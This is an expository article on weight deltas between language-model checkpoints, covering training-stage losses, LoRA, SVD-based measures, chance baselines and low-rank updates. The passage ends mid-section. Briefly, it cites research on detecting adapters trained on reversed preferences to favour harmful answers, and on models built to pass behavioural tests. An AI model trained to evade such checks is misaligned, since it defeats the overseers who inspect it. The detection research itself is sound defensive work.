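# What weight differences reveal about how a model was trained

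## Weight deltas and the training that produces them

A weight delta, written ΔW, is a neural network's weights after a period of training minus its weights before. Researchers compute it separately for each weight matrix. Engineers scale deltas and add them together to combine the skills of several large language models. Other researchers measure a delta's size, rank and direction to study the training that produced it.

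### Subtracting two checkpoints

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or word fragments) and outputs a probability for every possible next token. It represents each token as a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes the vector through a stack of layers. Most of the computation in a layer is multiplication by weight matrices. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) counts six of these matrices per layer in the standard Transformer design: four in the attention part, which carries information between tokens, and two in the feed-forward part, which handles each token separately.

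A weight matrix W turns an input vector x into an output vector h = Wx, where each output number is a weighted sum of the inputs. For example, a matrix with rows (2, 0, 1) and (0, 1, −1) turns the input (1, 3, 2) into (4, 1). If training changes the first row to (2, 0, 1.1), subtracting the old matrix from the new one gives a ΔW that is zero everywhere except for 0.1 in the first row, third column. For the same input, the first output rises by 0.2. Real matrices have thousands of rows and columns, and training usually changes many entries at once, but the arithmetic is the same.

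Developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at intervals during training. A stage's starting checkpoint is the one it begins training from. The choice of starting checkpoint matters because modern models go through several stages, and each stage after the first starts where an earlier one ended. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), a study that retrains the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, the stages are pretraining, midtraining, supervised fine-tuning, preference training and two rounds of reinforcement learning. Each stage after pretraining starts from the final weights of the one before it.

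Deltas along such a chain add up, so the difference between the pretrained model and the finished one is the sum of the changes from every later stage, and the largest stage dominates it. In *What a Weight Update Buys*, Shiromani (2026) estimates that a released supervised stage is roughly a tenth of the size of the starting weights and a released preference stage is between a ten-thousandth and a thousandth. A delta that spans both is therefore nearly all supervised fine-tuning. Studying the preference stage requires the checkpoint just before it, which developers often don't release. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) note in *Olmo 3* that Alibaba released no base model for Qwen 3 32B. Researchers often study the Olmo family because its developers published the checkpoints of every stage.

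### The stages and their losses

Training lowers a loss, a number that measures how far the model's output is from what the developers want. At each step, an algorithm computes the gradient, the direction in weight space in which the loss increases fastest, and uses it to shift the weights slightly to reduce the loss. The stages of training differ in the loss and the text used to compute it. In the formulas below, p is the probability that the model being trained assigns.

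Pretraining comes first and takes up most of the computation. Its loss for a document with tokens y₁, y₂ and so on is

−Σₜ log p(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

which is large wherever the model gave a low probability to the token that actually came next. The signal is the text itself, with no labels or grades. For Olmo 3 the text ran to as many as 5.9 trillion tokens, largely crawled web pages and academic PDFs. Ettinger and colleagues followed this with 100 billion tokens of midtraining on mathematics, code and question answering, and they deliberately mixed in instructions and worked reasoning. Material of the kind that belongs to later stages had therefore already shaped the "base" model.

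Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches the model to answer requests by imitation. Given a prompt x and an example answer y, the loss is

−Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

This is the pretraining loss, except that the sum runs over the answer only, so the model does not learn to produce the prompts (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Practical settings change too. For example, OLMo 2's developers cut the batch (the examples behind one weight update) from 1,024 or 2,048 full-length sequences in pretraining to 256 prompts. People once wrote most example answers, but according to Lambert, stronger models now generate most of them, as they did for the roughly one million examples behind Tülu 3, an openly documented training recipe from 2024.

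Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses comparisons. Each item of data is a prompt with two answers, a preferred one y⁺ and a rejected one y⁻. The loss that Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* is

−log σ( β [ log p(y⁺|x)/p₀(y⁺|x) − log p(y⁻|x)/p₀(y⁻|x) ] )

Here p₀ is a frozen reference model, normally the SFT model that the stage starts from. σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the model is kept close to the reference. The loss falls when the preferred answer's probability, relative to the reference, rises faster than the rejected answer's.

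The formula derives from reinforcement learning. Earlier methods trained a separate reward model on human preferences, then trained the language model towards high reward while penalising drift from the reference. Rafailov and colleagues started from the known solution to that problem, in which the best model is the reference reweighted by the exponential of reward over β. They rearranged it to express the reward through the ratio p/p₀, and substituted that into the usual statistical model of how rewards produce preferences. An intractable normalising term cancels because the preference model depends only on the difference between two rewards. The resulting formula needs no separate reward model and no sampling during training. Their method draws both answers from the reference model, but the pairs then stay fixed as the model changes. In practice, many developers reuse public sets of pairs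 generated by other models.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a name that *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced, replaces preferences with an automatic check. The model writes an answer, and a program compares it with the known solution of a mathematics problem or runs the code against tests. As *DéjàQ* (2026) sets it out, the reward R is 1 or 0. Written as a loss, with y sampled from the model itself, the objective is

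−E[ R(x, y) ] + β KL( p ‖ p₀ )

E is the average over prompts and sampled answers, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Some variants set β to zero, which removes the second term. Training is on-policy, meaning the current model generates the text it is trained on, so the text changes as the model does.

The reward cannot be differentiated directly, so the algorithms minimize a substitute loss. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) writes this loss as −A log p(y|x), where the advantage A measures how much better answer y to prompt x did than expected. GRPO, a common algorithm, estimates A by sampling several answers to the same prompt and comparing their rewards. If two of eight answers are correct, the average reward is 0.25, so the correct ones get an advantage of +0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25, before any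 rescaling. If all eight are correct, every advantage is zero and the prompt adds nothing to the gradient of this loss.

On-policy distillation is the newest regular member of the pipeline. A student model writes the text, as in RLVR, but a teacher model supplies the signal. In the form that Lambert gives, with q for the teacher's probabilities and y sampled from the student, the loss is

E[ Σₜ KL( p(· | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) ‖ q(· | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) ) ]

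Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues had earlier used the same idea in *On-policy Distillation of Language Models* (2023), with the divergence taken in the other direction. They wanted to fix a mismatch between training and use in imitation. A student trained on answers it didn't generate doesn't encounter its own mistakes during training, but has to continue from them in use. Grading the student's own text token by token removes this mismatch and gives far more feedback than one pass-or-fail mark at the end. Lambert lists Qwen3, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro among the models trained with new forms of distillation, and several developers have recently used a version with many specialist teachers to merge separate skills into one model.

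Few real models go through all five stages in this order. Ettinger and colleagues also released "RL-Zero" versions of Olmo 3, which are valuable for comparison because they were trained with RLVR directly from the base model, without SFT or DPO first.

The individual training steps are similar across these losses, even though the losses look quite different. Apart from the KL penalty in RLVR, each step pushes the log-probability of particular tokens up or down, scaled by a coefficient. For pretraining and SFT the coefficient is always 1. DPO gives the preferred answer a positive coefficient and the rejected answer a negative one of equal size, and both are larger in size when the model currently ranks the pair wrongly. RLVR uses the advantage as the coefficient. On-policy distillation, in a common implementation that Lambert describes, uses log q − log p, which is positive when the teacher's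 probability q for a token is higher than the student's probability p. The stages therefore differ in the coefficient and in who wrote the text. ΔW is the sum of hundreds or thousands of such steps, and it is far from obvious that either difference will still be visible in the total.

### Full fine-tuning and LoRA

In full fine-tuning every entry of every matrix can change. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the method of Hu and colleagues, leaves the starting matrix W frozen and trains an addition to it:

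ΔW = BA

For a matrix with d rows and k columns, B is d by r and A is r by k, with the rank r much smaller than d or k. Training starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so ΔW is zero and the model behaves exactly like the starting checkpoint. A constant usually scales the product BA.

LoRA trains far fewer values than full fine-tuning. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the number of trainable values as the rank r times the sum of the input and output dimensions. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix at rank 8, that is 8 × 8,192 = 65,536 values, or 1/256 of the 16,777,216 in the full matrix. This is why people share fine-tuned models as LoRA adapters, small files that hold only the A and B matrices.

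LoRA makes weight deltas easy to obtain, but they can be misleading. Multiplying B by A gives the delta ΔW directly, without subtracting one set of weights from another. The analysis has to use this product because many different pairs of B and A give the same ΔW. But a rank-8 adapter produces a delta of rank at most 8 whatever the loss or data, so the low rank is not evidence about either. The user also chooses which matrices receive an adapter, and ΔW is exactly zero in all the others.

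### Singular value decomposition

To look inside a delta, researchers break it into simple parts with the singular value decomposition (SVD), which exists for every matrix:

ΔW = UΣVᵀ = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each term pairs an input direction v with an output direction u, and its singular value σ gives the strength of the link. If the incoming vector has a component along v₁, the change in the output includes σ₁ times that component, pointing along u₁. The terms are ordered from strongest to weakest. The input directions are at right angles to one another, and so are the output directions. The tiny delta from earlier has a single term, with the third input as its input direction, the first output as its output direction, and a strength of 0.1.

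The rank is the number of terms with non-zero strength. A 4,096 by 4,096 delta can have up to 4,096 such terms, while the rank-8 adapter has at most eight. Researchers derive most of their measures of deltas from this list of terms, including how many directions carry most of the strength and the angle between two deltas' directions. They also decompose the starting weights to see whether training changed the model along directions that were already strong.

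### What "objective" means

Can one tell from ΔW alone which objective produced it? Paul (2026) asks nearly this question in *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, because someone who receives an adapter from a stranger could inspect its weights before running the model, whereas behavioural tests are slow and a model can be built to pass them. The answer depends on the meaning of "objective", which authors use in at least three ways.

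Some researchers use "training" to mean the loss. In *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training*, Nikolich, Kiselev and colleagues (2026) trained the same 4-billion-parameter model with each of six losses on a shared pool of a teacher's solutions to math problems. These losses include SFT on every solution, SFT on only the correct ones, DPO, and an "offline" GRPO that applies group-relative advantages to the teacher's fixed text. Offline GRPO keeps the reinforcement learning weighting of ordinary GRPO but drops its on-policy sampling.

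Zhu and colleagues classify training methods by the kind of signal used, so they group PPO, GRPO, DAPO and other algorithms as RLVR and contrast this group with SFT, although these algorithms' losses differ in detail.

Paul uses "objective" to cover what the data teach. He trained two groups of adapters with the same DPO loss and settings, both on reversed preferences, so that one group learned to favour harmful answers and the other unhelpful ones. He calls these different training objectives, but by the other two definitions they are the same objective with different data. A method that separates the two groups perfectly might still be unable to tell DPO from SFT. Without a qualifier, "objective" is best kept for the loss together with the kind of signal it is computed on.

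The question is harder to answer for released models, because their training stages differ in several ways at once. OLMo 2's SFT and DPO deltas, for example, come from different losses, data and starting checkpoints. There are three main views of what shapes a delta. The first emphasizes the objective. Zhu and colleagues argue that SFT changes a model along the strongest directions of its starting weights and that RLVR avoids them. The second emphasizes training settings such as learning rate, batch size, random seed and number format. In one case, Nikolich and colleagues found that a new seed changed the delta's direction much more than switching from plain SFT to SFT on correct answers only. The third emphasizes the data and the base model. Zhu and colleagues also report evidence for this view, because five RLVR runs from one model, with different data and algorithms, changed sets of weights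 that overlapped more than chance would predict.

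## How weight deltas are measured and compared

Researchers test these views by reducing each delta to a few numbers, such as its size, its rank and its angle to another delta. The same delta can look very different depending on the measure, so it helps to try them all on one small example.

Take a 3 by 3 starting matrix W with 4, 2 and 1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, written diag(4, 2, 1). It multiplies the first input by 4, the second by 2 and the third by 1. Its singular values are therefore 4, 2 and 1, and its singular directions are the coordinate axes. Now consider three deltas:

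- A has 0.3 in row 1, column 1.
- B has 0.3 in row 3, column 2.
- C has 0.3/√3, or about 0.173, in every diagonal position.

A strengthens W's strongest link. B creates a new link from the second input to the third output. C strengthens all three existing links by the same amount.

### Size

The Frobenius norm ‖ΔW‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The squared singular values have the same sum, so either list gives the same norm. Dividing by the norm of the starting weights gives the relative displacement:

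relative displacement = ‖ΔW‖ / ‖W‖

All three deltas have a norm of 0.3, and W has a norm of √21, about 4.58, so each relative displacement is 0.065. Shiromani computes relative displacement over all of a model's weights at once. His values range from about 0.0005 for the RLVR stage of the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 to 0.38 for a long stretch of Olmo 3's pretraining.

Relative displacement doesn't distinguish A, B and C. Paul found the same problem in a pilot study of six adapters from his harmful-answer and unhelpful-answer groups. After the same number of training steps, the two groups had identical norms, and a classifier that used only norms did worse than guessing. A classifier that used measures of rank separated them perfectly, though the sample was very small. A single figure for the whole model also doesn't show whether the change is spread over every layer or concentrated in one.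 The size of a change doesn't determine its effect on the model's predictions either, so Shiromani introduced leverage as a separate measure.

### Rank

The exact rank is of little use for full fine-tuning. Any small irregularity in the entries gives every singular value a non-zero size, so nearly every real delta has full rank. Researchers use softer counts instead. The stable rank compares the total squared strength with the squared strength of the top direction:

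stable rank = ‖ΔW‖² / σ₁² = (σ₁² + σ₂² + …) / σ₁²

The effective rank, in the form Paul uses, starts by turning the singular values into shares that sum to 1. It then takes the exponential of the entropy of those shares, where entropy measures how evenly they are spread:

effective rank = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ), where pᵢ = σᵢ / (σ₁ + σ₂ + …)

If k singular values are equal and the rest are zero, both measures equal k. A and B therefore score 1 on both, and C scores 3.

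Stable rank and effective rank can differ widely on less tidy deltas. Suppose a delta has one singular value of 10 and a hundred of 1. Its stable rank is (100 + 100)/100 = 2, while its effective rank is about 89. Stable rank squares the singular values, so the weak directions count for little, but together they make up ten elevenths of the unsquared sum that effective rank uses. Whether some kind of training gives "low-rank" updates therefore depends on which measure is used.

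Whether a stable rank is low also depends on what noise would produce. A square matrix of independent random numbers has a stable rank of about a quarter of its width, or roughly 1,000 for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix. A stable rank of 100 would be low by comparison.

Neither measure indicates which directions a delta uses. A and B have the same rank by every definition, but they change W in quite different ways.

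### Cosine and principal angles

The simplest way to compare the directions of two deltas is to treat each matrix as one long vector. The cosine of the angle between them is the sum of the products of matching entries, divided by the two norms:

cosine = ⟨Δ₁, Δ₂⟩ / (‖Δ₁‖ ‖Δ₂‖)

The cosine is 1 for deltas that point the same way, 0 for deltas at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. A and B have a cosine of 0 because no position is non-zero in both. A and C are both non-zero in one position, which gives (0.3 × 0.173)/(0.3 × 0.3), or 0.58. *Witness Overlap* (2026), a study of how to trace relationships between released models, computes the cosine separately for each weight matrix. Nikolich and colleagues also compute a single cosine over all the matrices together, which gives the most weight to the matrices that changed most.

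The cosine between two deltas is high only if they link the same inputs to the same outputs. Suppose one delta's only nonzero entry is 0.3 in row 1, column 1, and another's is 0.3 in row 2, column 1. Both respond to the first input, but they send it to different outputs, so their cosine is 0. To detect when deltas share only inputs or only outputs, researchers use principal angles to compare the input directions and the output directions separately.

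Principal angles compare two subspaces, which are flat sets of directions such as a line or a plane. *Analysis of singular subspaces under random perturbations* (Wang, 2024) gives the standard definition for two subspaces of dimension k. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between a unit vector in one subspace and a unit vector in the other. Each later angle is the smallest between vectors at right angles to those already chosen, for k angles in total. For example, the floor and a wall of a room share the line where they meet, so their principal angles are 0° and 90°.

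In practice one takes the top k singular directions of each delta as the columns of two matrices, U₁ and U₂. The singular values of U₁ᵀU₂ are the cosines of the principal angles. Many papers condense them into one number, the mean squared cosine:

overlap = ‖U₁ᵀU₂‖² / k

The overlap is 1 for identical subspaces and 0 for subspaces at right angles. In the example of two deltas that share only an input, the input overlap is 1 and the output overlap is 0. *Witness Overlap* uses input directions, while *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?* (2026), which compares adapters trained on different teachers' answers, uses output directions, so their values are not directly comparable.

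Overlap ignores sign and the strength of each direction within the top k. A delta and its exact negative therefore have an overlap of 1, although their cosine is −1. This could matter for preference training, where exchanging the preferred and rejected answers should push the weights in roughly the opposite direction. In *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (2026), a DPO run had an overlap of 0.28 with a repeat using another random seed and 0.27 with a "swapped" DPO run, which presumably made this exchange.

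The top direction is also ambiguous when singular values are tied. All of C's singular values are equal, so any direction can serve as its top one. When two of a delta's singular values are close, a small disturbance can change their order or mix their directions, so an angle between top directions means little.

### Drift and rotation of the starting weights

The remaining measures compare the full weight matrix before and after training. Zhu and colleagues use two of them to argue that RLVR preserves the structure of the pretrained weights. One is the drift of the singular values:

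drift = ‖σ(W + ΔW) − σ(W)‖ / ‖σ(W)‖

where σ(W) is the list of W's singular values from strongest to weakest. A changes the list from (4, 2, 1) to (4.3, 2, 1), a drift of 0.065. B changes it only to about (4, 2.03, 0.99), a drift of 0.007.

Drift can never exceed relative displacement. Mirsky's theorem, which Wang states in its general form, limits the change in the list of singular values to the norm of the delta, and the list σ(W) has the same norm as W. Drift equals relative displacement for A and C, and is about a ninth of it for B. Because of this limit, a very small delta must have a very small drift, whatever produced it. If RLVR moves the weights a hundredth as far as SFT does, low drift alone doesn't show that RLVR avoids changing the singular values. Dividing drift by relative displacement would be a fairer comparison.

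The other measure is the rotation of the principal subspace, which is the span of the top k singular directions of the starting weights W. The principal angles between this subspace and the corresponding subspace of W + ΔW give the amount of rotation. The input and output subspaces can rotate by different amounts.

For B with k = 2, the first output direction stays where it was, and only the second tilts towards the third axis. The relevant part of the new matrix is the 2 by 2 block M with rows (2, 0) and (0.3, 1). Its output directions are the eigenvectors of MMᵀ, the directions that MMᵀ stretches without turning. MMᵀ has rows (4, 0.6) and (0.6, 1.09), so the tilt θ satisfies

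tan 2θ = 2 × 0.6 / (4 − 1.09)

which gives 11.2°. The same calculation with MᵀM gives a tilt of 5.5° for the inputs. The output tilt is about twice as large because the second singular value, 2, is twice the third.

| Delta | Relative displacement | Stable rank | Cosine with A | Singular-value drift | Output rotation, k = 2 | Input rotation, k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.065 | 1 | 1 | 0.065 | 0° | 0° |
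| B | 0.065 | 1 | 0 | 0.007 | 11.2° | 5.5° |
| C | 0.065 | 3 | 0.58 | 0.065 | 0° | 0° |

B would look almost harmless if only drift were measured, and rotation alone would not detect A or C. Rotation also depends on the choice of k. At k = 1, B produces zero rotation because the strongest direction stays fixed.

### Wedin's bound

How far can a delta of a given size rotate a principal subspace? Wedin's theorem of 1972 gives a limit. In the form that Zhu and colleagues use, with θ as the largest principal angle,

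sin θ ≤ ‖ΔW‖₂ / (σₖ − σₖ₊₁)

The numerator is the spectral norm, which is the delta's largest singular value. The denominator is the gap between the last singular value inside the subspace and the first one outside it. A and B both have a spectral norm of 0.3 and a gap of 2 − 1 = 1, so the bound is 17.5°. This is a worst case, and actual rotations can be smaller. B turns the output subspace by 11.2°, and A doesn't turn it at all.

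The gap is a property of the starting weights, so the same delta can have very different effects on different matrices. If W were diag(4, 1.1, 1), B would rotate the top-2 output subspace by about 40°. The bound on the sine would be 0.3/0.1 = 3, which is uninformative because a sine never exceeds 1. When two layers rotate by different amounts, the cause may be the gaps in the pretrained matrices rather than the training.

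Zhu and colleagues state the theorem slightly too strongly, because they take both singular values from the starting matrix. In the exact theorem, as Wang states it, σₖ comes from the starting matrix but σₖ₊₁ comes from the changed one. Zhu and colleagues' version can fail. For example, a delta that is zero except in rows and columns 2 and 3, where it has the rows (−0.18, 0.24) and (0.24, 0.18), has a spectral norm of 0.3. It turns the top-2 subspace of diag(4, 2, 1) by 18.4°, but their version gives a limit of 17.5°. The changed matrix has a third singular value of 1.1, so the correct gap is 0.9 and the correct limit is 19.5°.

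*Spectral Methods for Data Science* (2020) gives a version that needs only the starting gap. Its denominator is that gap minus the delta's norm, and its numerator gains a factor of √2. The subtraction makes little difference when the delta is much smaller than the gap. But deep in a pretrained matrix's spectrum, thousands of singular values are packed closely together, so many gaps are tiny.

Wedin's exact numerator is also more informative than the delta's full norm because it measures only the part of the delta that connects the top-k directions to the rest. For A, that part is zero. Wang proves a tighter bound for independent Gaussian noise added to a low-rank matrix. This bound divides most of the noise by σₖ, which is usually much larger than the gap. Training updates aren't independent noise, so the result doesn't apply to them directly, but it illustrates how loose the general bound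 can be.

### Chance levels and reference runs

A cosine as small as 0.06 between two weight deltas may reflect a relationship when the deltas have many dimensions. Two random vectors in d dimensions have a cosine of typical size 1/√d, positive or negative. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million entries, so the typical cosine between two random matrices of that size is 1/4,096, or about 0.00024. A cosine of 0.06 is about 250 times larger.

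LoRA deltas have fewer effective dimensions than their number of entries suggests, especially if two runs start from the same random A. If A hardly changes during training, a rank-8 delta of this size can vary only through the 4,096 × 8 = 32,768 entries of B, which raises the chance level to about 0.0055. Nikolich and colleagues call DPO "orthogonal" to their SFT-like methods because the cosines are near 0.06, but that is still about eleven times the chance level. Those cosines are probably not accidental, although they are small in practical terms, since at 0.06 one delta accounts for only 0.4% of the other's squared length.

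The expected overlap between two random k-dimensional subspaces of a d-dimensional space is exactly k/d. *Connecting Parameter Magnitudes and Hessian Eigenspaces at Scale using Sketched Methods* (2025) proves this and confirms it by simulation. The result holds because a random k-dimensional subspace captures, on average, a fraction k/d of any fixed vector's squared length, and the overlap averages that fraction over k vectors. With k = 16 and d = 4,096, the expected overlap is about 0.004.

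Measured in degrees, most random subspaces are nearly perpendicular to each other. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) reports a mean principal angle of 88.7° for low-rank random subspaces of a space with about 4,000 dimensions. The first principal angle is lower than the mean because it is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. For random subspaces of dimension k = 16 in a space of dimension d = 4,096, it is roughly 83°. A paper that reports only the first angle needs a random baseline for that angle, not for the mean.

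Each measure needs its own chance level. *GCPO* (2026), a paper on constraining the geometry of reinforcement learning updates, derives one for the share of an update that falls in the principal subspace of the starting weights. It counts a component as inside if either its input side or its output side is among the top k. For a random update of a d₁ by d₂ matrix, the expected share is

1 − (d₁ − k)(d₂ − k) / (d₁d₂)

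If the top k are a tenth of the directions on each side, the expected share is 19%. An update with 10% of its squared size in the principal subspace would therefore have less there than expected, even though 10% might seem like the natural baseline.

For some kinds of matrices, the cosine expected by chance is above zero. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) compares matrices of the form WᵀW, which have no negative eigenvalues, so the cosine between any two of them can't be negative. The mean cosine for 1,000 random pairs was 0.14. The paper builds its baseline from the actual data because even unrelated matrices can overlap more than usual if a model's internal vectors occupy only a few directions.

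Every fine-tuning run on a given model passes text through the same layers, so the deltas from different runs are likely to agree somewhat, whatever the objective. Nikolich and colleagues report a median angle of 76° for unrelated runs, well below what random subspaces would produce. Agreement above chance is therefore weak evidence that two runs share an objective.

Repeating the same run provides a second reference point. On the small model SmolLM2-360M, *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* found top-16 overlaps of 0.34 to 0.51 between two training runs that differed only in seed, and 0.12 to 0.13 between runs on different data. Random subspaces scored 0.02, so the runs on different data overlapped far more than chance, but much less than repeated runs did. The runs on different data had nearly the same stable rank, which again shows that rank reveals little about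 direction.

*Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?* divides the overlap between adapters with different teachers by a reference value, the overlap between adapters with the same teacher but different halves of the data. A ratio of 1 means that changing the teacher had no effect beyond that of changing the data, and a ratio near 0 means that changing the teacher sharply redirected the update.

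### Why deltas need a common starting checkpoint

All comparisons between deltas assume that a given row or column means the same thing in both models. Independently trained networks don't satisfy this assumption because the hidden units in a layer have no natural order. Swapping two units, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, doesn't change the function the network computes.

Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, write the swap with a permutation matrix P, which reorders the entries of a vector. If W₁ feeds into a hidden layer and W₂ reads from it, the replacement is

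W₁ → PW₁ and W₂ → W₂Pᵀ

with the same reordering for any constants added at that layer. The second change cancels the first. A plain network with three layers of 512 units has about 10³⁴⁹⁸ equivalent arrangements, and the random seed determines which of them training reaches.

Subtracting the weights of two networks gives a meaningless result if their hidden units are in different orders. Suppose W₁ is diag(4, 2) and a second network is identical except that its two hidden units are swapped. Both networks compute the same function, but the difference between the two matrices has rows (−4, 2) and (4, −2), and the relative displacement is 1.41.

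Ainsworth and colleagues align independently trained networks before comparing them. One of their methods pairs units that have similar incoming and outgoing weights. Finding the best pairing for all layers at once is computationally intractable, so they improve one layer at a time until the pairings stop changing, which takes from seconds to a few minutes. They test the alignment by moving in a straight line from one set of weights to the other and checking whether the loss rises along the way. For two independently trained ResNet image classifiers on a standard dataset of small images, they found no such rise after alignment.

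However, Ainsworth and colleagues construct a counterexample in which no reordering removes the barrier, and a barrier remained in their tests on the larger ImageNet dataset. *Robustness and Regularization in Hierarchical Re-Basin* (2025) re-examined the method and found a much bigger loss of performance than Ainsworth and colleagues had reported.

*Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi and colleagues, 2025) explains that transformers are even harder to align because reordering units doesn't cover all their symmetries. In many transformers, one can rotate the vectors that pass between layers and compensate in the surrounding weights without changing the output. Within an attention head, one can also apply any invertible matrix to one weight matrix and its inverse to the partner. When Theus and colleagues included these symmetries, they found paths with little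 or no barrier between independently trained GPT-2 models.

Starting from the same checkpoint avoids most of this trouble, because the units are already in a fixed order when training begins. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (2026) describes a 2020 finding that networks trained from the same partly trained checkpoint, but with different randomness, can be connected by a straight line in weight space along which loss stays low, without aligning their units. Fine-tuning usually moves the weights much less than pretraining does, so it is even less likely to reorder the units.

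Both deltas should also be measured from the checkpoint just before the stage under study, or a larger change from an earlier stage will dominate the comparison. Suppose two developers run unrelated preference training on the same SFT model. The shared SFT change has norm 0.1, each preference change has norm 0.001, and all three changes are at right angles to each other. The two deltas have a cosine similarity of 0 when measured from the SFT model, but 0.9999 when measured from the pretrained model.

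### Comparing LoRA adapters

Different pairs of LoRA factors can give the same ΔW for the same reason that an attention head's matrices are ambiguous. For any invertible r by r matrix G,

(BG)(G⁻¹A) = BA

If an adapter's B matrix is doubled and its A matrix is halved, the model behaves exactly as before, but the norm of B doubles. *GPart* (2026) concludes that any quantity that changes under this kind of substitution describes how the adapter is split into B and A, not the adapter itself.

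Ranking the r columns of B, each paired with its matching row of A, by importance can give an arbitrary result. Under the conditions of a theorem in *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026), deleting one of these pairs can change the product BA by any amount at or above the product's smallest non-zero singular value, depending only on the choice of G.

The product BA does not have this ambiguity, so its norm, rank, cosines and principal angles can be compared across adapters for the same starting model. *W2T* (2026), which predicts what an adapter does from its weights, therefore first converts each adapter to the SVD of ΔW. The SVD can be computed from the thin factors without building the full matrix. Comparisons of size must also include LoRA's scaling constant, because two adapters with the same B and A but different constants have different deltas.

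Multiplying B by G can mix B's columns, but it doesn't change the subspace they span. *LoRA-Muon* (2026) proves that the projections onto both factors' subspaces stay the same under any such substitution. One can therefore compare the span of B's columns between two adapters, but not the columns themselves.

Even the product BA depends on LoRA's random initialization. All its input directions lie in the span of A's rows. Because B starts at zero, A has no gradient at first, so at a low learning rate it stays close to its random initial values. Nikolich and colleagues trained the same model with the same loss under two seeds and found a cosine of only 0.07 between the deltas at their lowest learning rate, rising to 0.36 at the highest. The top output directions agreed almost perfectly, with a cosine of 0.99, while the top input directions had a cosine of 0.07. There was no loss barrier on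 the straight line between the two solutions, so in practice they were the same solution. A low cosine between LoRA runs with different seeds can thus come almost entirely from the random A. When comparing six losses, Nikolich and colleagues gave every run the same initial A. This removes that source of difference, but it also makes the deltas more alike than they would be if each run started from its own random A.

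## Why fine-tuning updates are often low-rank, and when they are not

Training tends to change a weight matrix most along a few directions, because the matrix's gradient is a sum over tokens, and the tokens in a batch have a lot in common.

### How the gradient builds up

Take one layer, h = Wx, and one token. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the output h, so gᵢ is the rate at which the loss rises as the i-th output rises. Increasing the entry Wᵢⱼ by a small amount increases hᵢ by that amount times xⱼ. The gradient for Wᵢⱼ is therefore gᵢxⱼ, and the gradient for the whole matrix is the outer product gxᵀ. It has rank one because every row is a multiple of xᵀ. For a batch of n tokens, the products add up:

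G = g₁x₁ᵀ + g₂x₂ᵀ + … + gₙxₙᵀ

A sum of n such products has rank at most n, but this limit rarely matters. A batch of 256 answers with 300 tokens each gives 76,800 products, far more than a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix needs for full rank.

The gradient is concentrated in the components that tokens share. Suppose each token's product is the sum of a rank-one component common to all tokens and a remainder that varies independently, and that the common component has 1% of the squared size. Adding up 10,000 tokens multiplies the common component's squared size by 10,000², because it always points the same way, but multiplies the remainder's by only about 10,000, because its parts mostly point in different directions. The common component then makes up about 99% of the total, and the stable rank of G is close to 1. Real tokens share many components to different degrees, so real singular values fall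 off more gradually.

The loss sets the coefficients in this sum. SFT weights every token equally, so anything common to the example answers accumulates. GRPO and DPO give good and bad answers opposite weights that sum to zero, so any component the answers share cancels, at least when they have the same length. This is a weak reason to expect less concentrated deltas from DPO and RLVR than from SFT, because the difference between good and bad answers could itself lie along a few directions.

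ΔW also depends on how the optimiser transforms the gradients. Adam, the usual choice, divides each entry of the gradient by a running estimate of its typical size, so its first step is close to the learning rate times the sign of each entry. Taking signs can raise the rank. For example, the matrix with rows (2, 1, 1), (1, −1, 2) and (1, 2, −1) has rank 2, since the first row is the sum of the other two, but its matrix of signs has rank 3. If the gradient's strong directions drift over thousands of steps, ΔW spreads over more directions too. The structure of the gradient therefore makes a concentrated ΔW likely, but not certain.

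### Intrinsic dimension and the case for LoRA

The idea that fine-tuning needs few degrees of freedom is older than LoRA. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, treated all of a model's weights as one long vector θ and trained it in the form

θ = θ₀ + P(z)

Fine-tuning can be restricted to weights of the form θ₀ + Pz, where θ₀ is the starting checkpoint, z is a list of d trainable numbers, and P is a fixed random projection that spreads those numbers over all the weights. The intrinsic dimension is the smallest d that reaches 90% of full fine-tuning's score. For RoBERTa-Large, a text-classification model with 355 million weights, storing P as an ordinary random matrix would have taken 1.42 terabytes at d = 1,000, so the experiments used a structured random transform that needs far less memory.

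The intrinsic dimension depends heavily on the starting checkpoint as well as on the task. In the version that also learns a scale for each layer, RoBERTa-Large needed only 207 numbers to learn to recognise paraphrases from about 3,700 examples, and 774 for a similar task with 363,000 pairs of questions. The smaller BERT-Base needed 1,608 and 8,030 on the same tasks. Aghajanyan and colleagues also pretrained a RoBERTa-Base from scratch and found that the intrinsic dimension of six tasks fell steadily during pretraining, although pretraining never used those tasks. Across a range of released models, larger ones tended to need fewer numbers.

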